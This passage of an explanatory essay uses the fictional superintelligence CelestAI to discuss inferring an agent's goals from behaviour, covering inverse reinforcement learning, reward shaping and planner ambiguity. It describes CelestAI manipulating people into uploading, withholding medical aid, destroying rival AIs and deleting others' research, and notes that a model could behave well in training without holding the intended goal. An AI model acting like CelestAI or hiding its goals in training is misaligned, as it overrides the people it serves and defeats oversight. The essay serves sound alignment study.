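A LessWrong commenter thinks CelestAI herself is like this and calls the pony clause an inaccurate summary of her goal. According to the comment, she wants to satisfy human values, often takes inspiration from the cartoon, and lets people stay human if they prefer. The comment is partly a joke, apparently written for AI systems that might read it later. It relies on spin-off films in which humans exist in the My Little Pony universe, and on a fan story with humans in CelestAI's world.

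The summary of iceman's own story contradicts the comment. Uploading requires becoming a pony, and CelestAI alters people's minds so that they can control their new bodies and find other ponies attractive. Lars hates his first month as a pony, and CelestAI could have spared him most of that misery if she had been free to give him a human body inside the game. She also keeps correcting her statements to add "through friendship and ponies". The comment may be right about the CelestAI of the fan story, so it can count only in the largest version of the record, which includes other writers' work.

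She also lets a man die when she could have given him medical aid, while she is still trying to persuade him to upload. If ponies were only her preferred method, giving him that aid would have been a reasonable second best. But TV Tropes offers another explanation, that refusing to help anyone who won't upload is the best strategy for making people upload. The episode is therefore consistent with ponies being a constraint, but doesn't prove that they are.

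It's harder to tell a constraint from a heavily weighted part of the goal, because a large enough weight k would also lead CelestAI to make everyone a pony. One difference would show up once she had completely satisfied someone's values. CelestAI would still have a reason to add more ponies to that person's life if ponies were part of the goal, but not if they were only a constraint.

The clause can't cover everything she does, whatever its form, because deleting Hanna's research from other people's servers involves neither friendship nor ponies. It must restrict how she satisfies values, but not how she gathers resources or removes threats. "Ponies" is also flexible, since she departs from the cartoon in several places, sometimes so that she can make fewer changes to people's minds.

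### Three candidates

Three ways of combining people's satisfaction, four readings of "values" and three of "through" already give 36 combinations. Most of the disagreement about CelestAI concerns "values", so the three candidates here differ only in how they read that word. All three add up satisfaction across people, use the definition of "human" in Hanna's program, and treat the pony clause as a constraint. Hanna's rules about consent and honesty also apply to each of them.

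- P: fulfil the wishes people now have. P = Σᵢ Σₜ g(wᵢ, t)
- M: fulfil whatever wishes they have after changes they agreed to. M = Σᵢ Σₜ g(aᵢₜ, t)
- F: maximise felt satisfaction. F = Σᵢ Σₜ sᵢₜ

Here, i is a person who meets the definition and t is a day. The two Σ signs mean that CelestAI adds up the scores for every person on every day. The function g gives a number from 0 to 1 for how fully a set of wishes is coming true on a given day, whether or not the person knows it.

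In P, wᵢ is the set of wishes that person i has when CelestAI first deals with them, so "now" is a fixed date for each person. For a pony she creates, wᵢ is the set of wishes she gives it at the start. In M, aᵢₜ is the set of wishes that the person has on day t, after any changes from growing up, from ordinary experience, or from alterations to their mind that they have agreed to. In F, sᵢₜ is how satisfied the person feels on day t, also from 0 to 1, and wishes matter only if they affect that feeling.

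An invented case shows how the candidates differ. Ruth, an uploaded astronomer, wants to discover real comets. CelestAI can send Ruth observations from real telescopes, in which discoveries are rare. She can offer to alter Ruth's mind so that Ruth loves baking instead, knowing that Ruth would accept. Or she can fill Ruth's sky with invented comets and let her believe they are real. None of these options breaks the rules, because Ruth would agree to the alteration and CelestAI owes honesty only to Hofvarpnir's employees. The table gives made-up daily scores for Ruth's life after each choice.

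| CelestAI's choice | P | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real observations | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A change of mind, then baking | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Invented comets | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If CelestAI's goal is P, she sends the real observations. If it is M, she changes Ruth into a contented baker, and if it is F, she invents the comets. The best choice is therefore different for each candidate.

Choices between two options would also be informative. If her only options were to send real observations or offer the change, choosing the observations would count against both M and F. If she could choose only between real and invented comets, choosing the real ones would count against F but wouldn't distinguish P from M.

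M also gives CelestAI a reason to influence what people agree to. If Ruth were going to refuse the change, the real observations would be the best choice under both M and P. But an agent with goal M would gain by persuading her to accept, since a baker's wishes are easier to fulfil than an astronomer's. An agent with goal P would have no reason to persuade her, because her new wishes wouldn't count.

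### Why approving words hide the choice

People may approve of the goal "satisfy human values" before noticing that it has several readings, because each person fills the gaps with the reading they like. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard for this kind of mistake. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then use what those machines learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky had warned that the result might be a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture of a smile wouldn't fool it.

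Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them belongs in a category. Suppose a machine learns "smile" from three smiles, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as examples of what isn't one. It can later easily distinguish a smiley face made of molecules from a person's smile. But a category that includes the molecular face fits the training examples just as well as one that excludes it, so the examples don't determine whether that face counts as a smile.

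He illustrated the problem with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic training set would leave an enormous number of these ways consistent with its labels, so the machine's response to a new image depends on how it generalises.

Yudkowsky also told a story, which he said might not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 100 photographs and correctly sorted another 100 that the researchers had kept back. It then failed the Pentagon's tests, because every photograph of a tank had been taken on a cloudy day and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Similarly, a candidate utility function can fit every recorded act of an agent and still fail when circumstances change.

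People rarely notice how much of their own judgement goes into a category. Hibbard thought a molecular smiley face obviously wasn't a smile, but according to Yudkowsky, this seemed obvious because Hibbard didn't want an AI to make such things. New technology also creates cases that no earlier example covers. A machine couldn't use pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks to decide whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then had to think about life support. Similarly, Hanna's definition of "human" worked as expected on Earth and gave a surprising result only when CelestAI met a six-limbed species.

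Defining a category directly is also difficult, and Yudkowsky refers readers to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" on this point. A gardener who tells a robot to produce as many ripe tomatoes as possible by Friday may not think to add that it shouldn't dig up the roses or drain the neighbour's pond. Those limits matter to the gardener, but people don't need to state them to each other.

Yudkowsky uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the mistake of thinking that a simple word contains all the behaviour its user wants. Even a correct definition may not help if the goal itself is wrong. An AI that recognised human smiles perfectly could still maximise them by fixing everyone's face into a smile. The rival AI that CelestAI destroys was about to do something similar.

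An observer can guard against this by replacing each approving word with a neutral description. "CelestAI satisfies Ruth's values" sounds good in every row of the table above. "CelestAI changes Ruth so that she wants something easier" and "CelestAI makes Ruth believe she has found a comet" describe two of those rows more exactly and make it clear that they are different goals.

### Knowing what someone meant

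Hibbard's reply expresses a common hope that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers wanted. LessWrong writers have often answered that it probably would understand but might not care. A machine's ability to work out what a speaker meant is separate from whether its utility function makes that meaning a goal. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that understanding to steal from them.

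When CelestAI meets the six-limbed aliens, she knows that most people wouldn't call them human, but she follows the definition in her program. Her reply to Lars about coercion also rests on a programmed definition. An observer shouldn't reject a candidate utility function merely because it conflicts with what Hanna obviously meant, since CelestAI could know exactly what Hanna meant and pursue something else.

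The LessWrong argument also depends on the order of events. Programmers have to write the goal while the machine is still too limited to understand them. By the time it can understand their mistake, it already has the mistaken goal and will judge any proposed correction by that goal. Telling it to do what the programmers mean doesn't avoid the problem, because they would first have to specify what counts as their meaning in a form the early machine could use.

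Language models challenge this part of the argument. An article in Mindplex, an online magazine, claimed that predicting people's ethical judgements about everyday situations "is basically a solved problem". Its author cited earlier studies but relied mainly on anecdotes about GPT-4, so the claim is probably too strong. Still, a capable model can take a phrase like "satisfy human values", list several reasonable readings, and say which one a speaker probably intended. Developers therefore no longer have to define a goal before building a machine that can interpret it. They can train a model that already understands the phrase to act on that understanding.

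This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines can't learn the ordinary boundaries of such words. It doesn't show that training gives a model the right goal, because a model could interpret the phrase correctly and behave well in training for reasons other than having that goal. Success with everyday cases is also weak evidence of success with uploaded minds or alien species, about which people may have no settled judgement for a model to predict.

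Iceman objected in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* that nobody builds AIs the way Hanna built CelestAI, by giving them a goal stated in a phrase and having them extend it in ways that people would reject. That is a reason to doubt the story as a forecast, but it doesn't help an observer trying to explain a CelestAI that already exists.

Such an observer could ask a language model which reading of the phrase Hanna probably had in mind. The answer would be useful evidence about her intentions but less reliable evidence about the program she wrote. For example, the model would very likely exclude six-limbed aliens from "human", as most people would, but CelestAI includes them.

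## Finding which candidates no behaviour could separate

The choice about Ruth separates P, M and F because each leads CelestAI to a different act. Other pairs of formulas lead to the same acts in every situation, so an observer will never find evidence to decide between them. Finding these pairs first saves a good deal of work.

This section assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and that the observer knows what it believes. Dropping these assumptions can only add to the goals that fit the agent's behaviour. A utility or reward function is identifiable from a given kind of behaviour if that behaviour could distinguish it from every other function, except those that would always lead to the same choices. The kind of behaviour matters because an agent's behaviour in one world may fit several goals that its behaviour in many different worlds could distinguish.

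### Working backwards from a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor and a reward function. A reinforcement learning program looks for the policy that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the policy and every part of the process except the reward function, and looks for that function.

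Suppose CelestAI decides when to upload one willing person. She receives a reward of e for each step the person stays on Earth, u for the step in which she uploads the person, and l for each step of uploaded life, which lasts forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Uploading the person at once is then worth u + 0.9l + 0.81l + … = u + 9l, and leaving the person on Earth forever is worth e + 0.9e + 0.81e + … = 10e. If she uploads the person at once, the observer can infer that u + 9l is at least 10e.

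The observer learns only that one inequality about three unknown numbers. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general result, which has the same form. Each action that the agent passes over in a state gives one inequality, and a reward function fits the policy if and only if it satisfies all of them, as a great many usually do.

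A constant reward always fits. If e, u and l are all 1, both sides of the inequality equal 10. When an agent gains the same from every act, whatever it does is optimal, so no experiment can rule out a constant reward for a perfect maximiser. Amin and Singh define success so that their method must find the right answer when the true reward varies, but may return anything when it is constant.

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. The unit of a reward function is too, so CelestAI would act the same if every reward were twice as large. The reward function's zero is arbitrary only if the process never ends. In that case, adding 3 points to the reward at every step wouldn't change what CelestAI does. But if a person's death stopped the rewards, the extra points would give CelestAI a new reason to postpone the death.

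Situations that never arise leave a more serious gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that rewards in such situations can change freely without affecting what the agent does. For example, if nobody's wishes ever changed, whatever CelestAI did, the formulas P and M would agree on the score of every history.

### Valuing the life or the event

The remaining ambiguity is harder to notice. Designers sometimes speed up a program's learning by adding rewards for progress, such as points for getting closer to a destination. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

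R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the deduction by considering cycles. Suppose the potential is 0 on Earth and 10 in the game, and people could move both ways. Uploading someone would earn a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sending them home a step later would deduct 10, which is equivalent to 9 at the time of uploading, so the round trip would gain nothing. Without the deduction, CelestAI could collect points for ever by moving people back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this change, called potential shaping, is the only addition guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing more about the process.

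Now suppose the reward is 1 for each step on Earth, 0 for uploading and 2 for each step of uploaded life. Applying the potential above raises the reward for uploading from 0 to 9 and lowers the reward for each later step to 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 1. The table compares the two agents.

| | Values the life | Values the event |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step on Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for uploading | 0 | 9 |
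| Reward for each uploaded step | 2 | 1 |
| Upload at once | 18 | 18 |
| Wait one step, then upload | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Never upload | 10 | 10 |
| Upload at once, if uploaded life lasts two steps | 3.42 | 10.71 |

The first agent uploads people for the life they will have. The second gets most of its reward from the act of uploading and values a step in the game no more than a step on Earth. As long as uploaded life lasts for ever, both agents give every plan the same value and so always make the same choice.

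If the hardware were going to fail two steps after the upload, the two agents would choose differently. The first would get 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42 from uploading the person and 10 from never uploading them, so it would wait. The second would get 9 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 10.71 from uploading them, so it would do so even though the hardware would soon fail.

This is consistent with the theorem that potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, because the reward function of the agent that values the event is not fully shaped. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets the potential to 0 once a process has ended. Under a fully shaped reward function, the reward for the last step of uploaded life would therefore be 2 + 0 − 10 = −8, and the value of uploading would be 9 + 0.9 − 6.48 = 3.42,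 the same as for the first agent. The agent that values the event instead receives 1 for the last step, as for every other step. If uploaded life never ends, there is no last step to reveal the difference.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. An observer who only wanted to copy CelestAI's decisions under the same conditions could use either column. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an observer who wants to understand an agent's motives needs the inferred preferences to match the real ones. An observer would also need the right column to predict what CelestAI would do when her hardware was failing.

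### What a second environment adds

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures how much ambiguity remains when an agent randomises, taking better actions more often but giving every action some chance. This agent reveals more than a perfect maximiser, because the frequencies of its actions show how much better one is than another. Even a constant reward would be detectable, because the agent would choose evenly among its actions.

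They proved that for any such policy π, and any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and v the value of being in each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. The sum covers every possible next state, λ controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and v combines present rewards with those expected later. The observer can choose any values for v and still get a reward function that fits the policy perfectly, so they can't learn anything about v from the policy.

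Counting gives the same result. With ten states and three actions, the reward function contains 30 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. That leaves ten numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues also found when a second set of observations removes this freedom. The observer watches two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or different consequences for their actions. The two situations have to be what they call value-distinguishing. Take any functions w and w̃ that assign numbers to states, and suppose that for every state and action

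w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

where the tildes mark the second situation. The condition holds if this equation forces at least one of the two functions to be constant. Each side describes a change to the rewards that has no effect on behaviour in one situation. If the equation had other solutions, the same change could go unnoticed in both. When the condition holds, either a single reward function fits both agents, up to an added constant, or none does.

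The two agents in the table show how a change of discount factor helps. If a point at the next step were worth only 0.4 of a point now, staying on Earth for ever would be worth 1.67 to both. Uploading at once would be worth 1.33 to the agent that values the life and 9.67 to the agent that values the event, so the first would stop uploading people and the second would continue.

If the situations are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward function. The result also depends on the form of reward the observer allows. As Skalse and Abate note, Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action, but not on the next state. The charge of −8 depends on the next state. If the observer allows such charges, potential shaping can hide the same difference in every environment, and only a change of discount factor might expose it.

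### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh gave the observer more control by letting it place the same agent in one environment after another, as a psychologist might put a mouse through several mazes.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y on the way. A second maze shows that it values y too. A third shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. Each new maze rules out reward functions that the earlier ones allowed.

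They also considered an observer who can make any action lead anywhere. This observer first compares squares in pairs to find the best and the worst, eliminating half the contenders in each experiment. In every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. This is the tomato gamble again, with the observer adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. One experiment can test every square at once, so about 21 experiments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 squares to within a hundredth of the difference between the lowest and highest.

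Few observers have such power, so Amin and Singh also tested one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring these rewards from a single maze. Even the best had an average error of more than 5 on the square where its estimate was furthest off. They also proved that an observer who can choose further mazes will do nearly as well as with any other strategy by always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions.

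### One history and no experiments

A reader of CelestAI's story can't design an environment to test her in. The reader has only one history, which shows what she did in the situations she reached, while her policy also covers the situations she didn't reach. According to Cao and colleagues, a single history can reveal a policy if it is long enough for every situation to recur many times, because the observer can count how often the agent takes each action. CelestAI's history doesn't meet this condition, since she meets the last human only once. Cao and colleagues note that when a process ends, the observer has to watch many separate runs.

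Even someone who watches every run of an agent can't infer some of its rewards. If the agent passes through a state exactly once no matter what it does, the reward there can be anything without affecting its choices. For example, CelestAI might enjoy or hate the first moment after Hanna switches her on, but CelestAI's actions would be the same either way.

She also influences which situations arise. By destroying rival AIs, she prevents anyone from seeing how she would share the world with one. People who deal with a real agent can learn more than a reader can, because they can vary their own behaviour and watch how the agent responds. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this idea by making the learner a participant in the game. The learner creates different environments for the other player and aims for something less than the exact reward function.

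More detail from the narrator wouldn't resolve an ambiguity that remains in the complete policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that if two reward functions produce the same policy, anything calculated from that policy is also the same for both, including a perfect account of the agent's acts. Settling the question requires another kind of evidence, such as Hanna's notes. A Hofvarpnir employee could also ask CelestAI whether she values uploading for its own sake, since she is allowed to tell employees only what she believes.

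In several similar episodes of the story, CelestAI persuades David, Lars, Rachel and others to upload. Together, these episodes are better evidence of her policy towards people who might upload than any one of them alone. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that collecting more data under the same conditions does not remove the ambiguity from shaping. If uploaded life lasts practically for ever in each episode, the hundredth upload is just as consistent as the first with CelestAI valuing the upload itself.

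Differences between the episodes can help more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that have the same features in different layouts. Lessons in one grid lead to a reward function that works in both, but lessons in the other leave an ambiguity that can cause mistakes in the first. A reader should therefore look for episodes in which the same act had different consequences for CelestAI.

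The terminally ill people who upload early don't help separate the two agents. If a man has one step left to live on Earth, both agents value leaving him there at only 1 and uploading him at 18. His illness makes uploading more attractive without showing why CelestAI wants it. A better test would be someone whose uploaded life she expected to be short. Such a case is possible in the story, because she allows some uploaded people to die at their own request. The reader would need an episode in which she foresaw the request and still had to decide whether to persuade the person to upload.

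A reader can also learn more from the episodes by predicting each one before reading it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises that person. Similarly, an episode that contradicts the reader's best guess rules out more candidates than one that confirms it.

### Does every agent maximise something?

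A more general objection is that the whole search is trivial, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. The broken-down vegetable robot, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to every history in which it stands still and 0 to every other. CelestAI likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which she does exactly what her policy prescribes and 0 to all others. No act of hers could conflict with this function, so saying that she maximises a utility function would tell us nothing about her. Cao and colleagues use a step-by-step version, which rewards the agent only for the action it was seen to take, to illustrate how little a perfect maximiser's behaviour reveals about its rewards.

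The objection is correct if any function is allowed. The usual reply is that a utility function explains behaviour only if it is much shorter than a list of the acts and predicts new ones. P fits on one line and predicts that CelestAI will send Ruth real observations. A function made to match CelestAI's policy has to contain the policy, so an observer who knows only the record can't write down the part that would cover Ruth. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell on this advantage of brevity. They remark that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does.

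The broken robot shows that the reply needs one more condition, which is that a goal has to predict better than explanations that don't involve a goal. "It wants to stand still" is short and correctly predicts what the robot will do tomorrow. But "its battery is flat" is just as short, and also predicts that the robot will move once somebody charges it.

Restricting the form of the function also makes the claim rule out some behaviour. Cao and colleagues showed that a reward function that depends only on states can't produce every pattern of behaviour by their randomising agent. With ten states and three actions, ten unknown values would have to satisfy 20 equations at once, which is impossible for most patterns. An observer who claimed that such an agent cared only about states could therefore turn out to be wrong.

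Brevity is an inexact standard because length depends on the language used. "Satisfy human values" is three words in English, but Hanna's program has to define each of them. Brevity also doesn't distinguish valuing the life from valuing the event, since each takes three numbers to write down: 1, 0 and 2, or 1, 9 and 1. Unless the record contains an upload that CelestAI expected to be short-lived, the observer should keep both candidates and report that they predict different choices when uploaded life is about to end.

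## Deciding what the agent believed and was able to do

Several goals can fit CelestAI's behaviour even if an observer knows exactly what she believes and assumes she never makes a mistake. In practice the observer also has to infer what she believed, which options she noticed and how well she chose among them. An act depends on all of these, so the same act can fit opposite goals.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Four tens are rare, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. If she judged by the cards, she expected to win, so she wants money, but if she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose, so she may want to flatter him with a big win. An observer can't tell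 which goal she has from the call alone, though it would help to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

### Assigning beliefs and desires together

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the interpreter can't start from any facts about Karl's mental life or the meanings of his words.

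Lewis's interpreter starts with the behaviour and life history of Karl, the person being interpreted, and applies two principles. Under the principle of rationalisation, the interpreter should assign Karl beliefs and desires that his behaviour would serve best, in the sense of maximising his expected utility. Under the principle of charity, these should be the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, assuming he shares our way of learning from evidence and our basic values. The interpreter works out what Karl's words mean only after this, using his attitudes towards speech.

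Suppose Karl drinks from a river. He may be thirsty and believe the water is clean, or he may want to die and believe it is poisoned. Both explanations make the act rational. The principle of charity supports the first explanation if Karl has seen other people drink there safely and has no reason to want to die.

Charity about beliefs is more useful for interpreting CelestAI than charity about values. She probably learns from evidence at least as well as we do, so the observer can assume she believes whatever her evidence supports. But she has to remind people that she doesn't think like a human. An observer who assumed she had human values might conclude that she kills Earth's animals because she doesn't realise they can suffer, when she more likely knows this and doesn't care.

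The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more everyday method, the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, people who know nothing about a chess computer's program still expect it to capture an undefended queen. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of being predictable in this way.

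If two assignments of beliefs and desires predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses Lewis and Dennett in connection with the thesis that there is never one uniquely correct interpretation. CelestAI is a special case because Hanna programmed a goal into her, so an observer can be wrong about that goal even if every prediction succeeds.

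Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what Karl thinks. He wasn't offering a practical method, and he gave his interpreter far more information than any reader of a story has. But stories use words like "persuades", which already attribute aims and beliefs, and Lewis withheld such descriptions from his interpreter. The entry "CelestAI persuaded David", for example, assumes something about what she was trying to do.

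In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had posed the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't a unique being. An interpreter can compare Karl with other people. CelestAI has few others of her kind for an interpreter to compare her with, and she destroys her rivals.

### One policy, many planners

A planner is the procedure an agent uses to turn its goal and beliefs into actions, including any mistakes it makes in doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. They assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy and how its world works, so watching the agent longer would reveal nothing new. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy, so that p(R) = π.

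Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward function and return π regardless. The table shows five pairs that would all lead CelestAI to send Ruth, the uploaded astronomer, real observations. Under P, which counts the wishes Ruth arrived with, real observations score 0.9, a change of mind followed by baking scores 0.1, and invented comets score 0.

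| Planner | Reward function | Why she sends real observations |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest score | P | 0.9 is the highest |
| Chooses the lowest score | −P | −0.9 is the lowest |
| Ignores the scores and follows her policy | 0 for everything | Her policy prescribes it |
| Chooses the highest immediate score | 1 for the act her policy prescribes, 0 for others | 1 is the highest |
| Chooses the lowest immediate score | −1 for the act her policy prescribes, 0 for others | −1 is the lowest |

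In the second row, CelestAI wants to frustrate Ruth's wishes but is so perfectly bad at pursuing this goal that she fulfils them. The same reversal works for any pair (p, R). If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both signs leaves the policy unchanged.

Experiments in new environments can't separate these pairs, because all of the pairs produce the same behaviour everywhere. The choice between them still matters to someone who wants to help her get what she wants, or to predict what she would do if her planner were upgraded. If an engineer turned the minimiser of −P into a maximiser of −P, she would start frustrating people's wishes.

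Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper can do if it wants to maximise an agent's reward function but has no idea what that function is. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so a short addition turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines can turn a program for the policy into any of the last three pairs in the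 table, so those pairs are close to the simplest possible. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so Occam's razor can't separate the first two rows.

The usual reply to the claim that every agent maximises something is that a goal should be much shorter than a list of the acts it explains. The fourth reward function weakens this reply because it doesn't need a list. An observer can define it as "1 for whatever a maximiser of P would do", which is nearly as short as P and makes the same predictions.

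Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable for a human is more complicated than these artificial ones, because it has to describe human biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need numbers for such effects, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could contrive a programming language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest.

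The conjecture is less convincing for CelestAI than for a human. If she has few biases, "choose the act with the highest score" may describe her planner well, and the first pair in the table could be about as simple as the others. Simplicity then wouldn't help us choose between the pairs, but it wouldn't favour a wrong one either.

### Replies that add assumptions

Some critics have suggested other measures of simplicity, such as one that penalises slow programs. The fourth pair seems slow, because its planner has to run the policy once for every act it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner able to read the reward function's code could recognise this pattern and run the policy only once. The third pair doesn't have this delay. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each of the last three pairs has a very simple half.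 Requiring the two halves to be equally complex excludes those pairs, but a mixture that uses the third pair in some situations and the fourth in the rest could still meet the requirement.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. If Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below a half, she wants him to win. This works only if the observer knows that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and someone studying a brain or a neural network has no labels to start from.

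The paper's answer is to make normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue one. People already do this when they judge each other's mistakes, and their judgements often agree. The researcher could start with a planner that is nearly rational and adjust it to fit the agent's behaviour. Assuming near-rationality counts against the perfect minimiser. But Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

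An obvious assumption about CelestAI is that Hanna, a leading expert on AI, built a program that pursues its stated goal rather than one that perfectly defeats the opposite goal. This is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how programmers work, and an observer couldn't infer it from CelestAI's acts alone.

### When a small error ruins the inference

No assumption about how the agent plans will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model of the agent leads to a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a slight error can produce a very wrong one. They study three standard models: an agent that always chooses the best act, and two that choose randomly, with better acts more likely. For each, they prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the inference to still work when the agent differs from the model.

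Whether an error matters depends on its kind. Suppose CelestAI chooses at random but favours better acts, and picks real observations for people like Ruth three times as often as baking. In a common version of this model, the difference in value between the two options is λ log 3, or about 1.1λ, where λ measures how random her choices are. An observer who uses twice the true λ will double every inferred difference. This is harmless, because the unit of a reward function is arbitrary.

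Suppose she sacrifices 500 units of satisfaction to launch a probe that will add x units at every step forever, starting now. If the observer assumes her discount factor is 0.99, the probe is worth 100x, and the observer concludes that x is at least 5. If the factor is really 0.999, the probe is worth 1,000x, and x could be as low as 0.5. An error of less than one per cent in the discount factor therefore changes the lower bound on x tenfold. If uploading one person is worth 2 units per step, the observer may wrongly conclude that she values launching a probe more than uploading a person.

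A small error ruins the inference when the calculation magnifies it, as happens here with a long future, or when two options are so close that the error reverses their order. Skalse and Abate cite evidence from Chan and colleagues that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them.

An incorrect list of options can also be disastrous, as Freedman and colleagues found in some cases. Suppose every telescope has been destroyed and CelestAI changes Ruth into a baker. Under P, this is now the best choice, since baking scores 0.1 and invented comets score 0. But an observer who thinks real observations were still possible will reject P, the right goal, even if they have described CelestAI's planner perfectly.

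### Whether superintelligence helps

If "superintelligent" means extremely good at achieving one's own goals, calling an agent superintelligent assumes something about its planner. This assumption rules out both minimisers in the table, which do as badly as possible by their own reward functions. The third and fourth pairs remain, because her policy perfectly maximises the reward function in each.

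CelestAI's high competence also makes carelessness an unlikely explanation when she repeatedly passes over an option that seems to serve some goal. But she may know that the option would fail, or she may have found a better one that the observer hasn't thought of. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be sure it won't knock the board over. Similarly, an observer can't list all the ways CelestAI might persuade someone, but can be fairly sure that her probes won't travel faster than light.

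The LessWrong page *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people can predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict each action. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a mind greater than his own. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Yet its programmers knew that it would try to win. The more confident they were in its ability, the more certain they could be that it would win, even though they became less certain of its next move.

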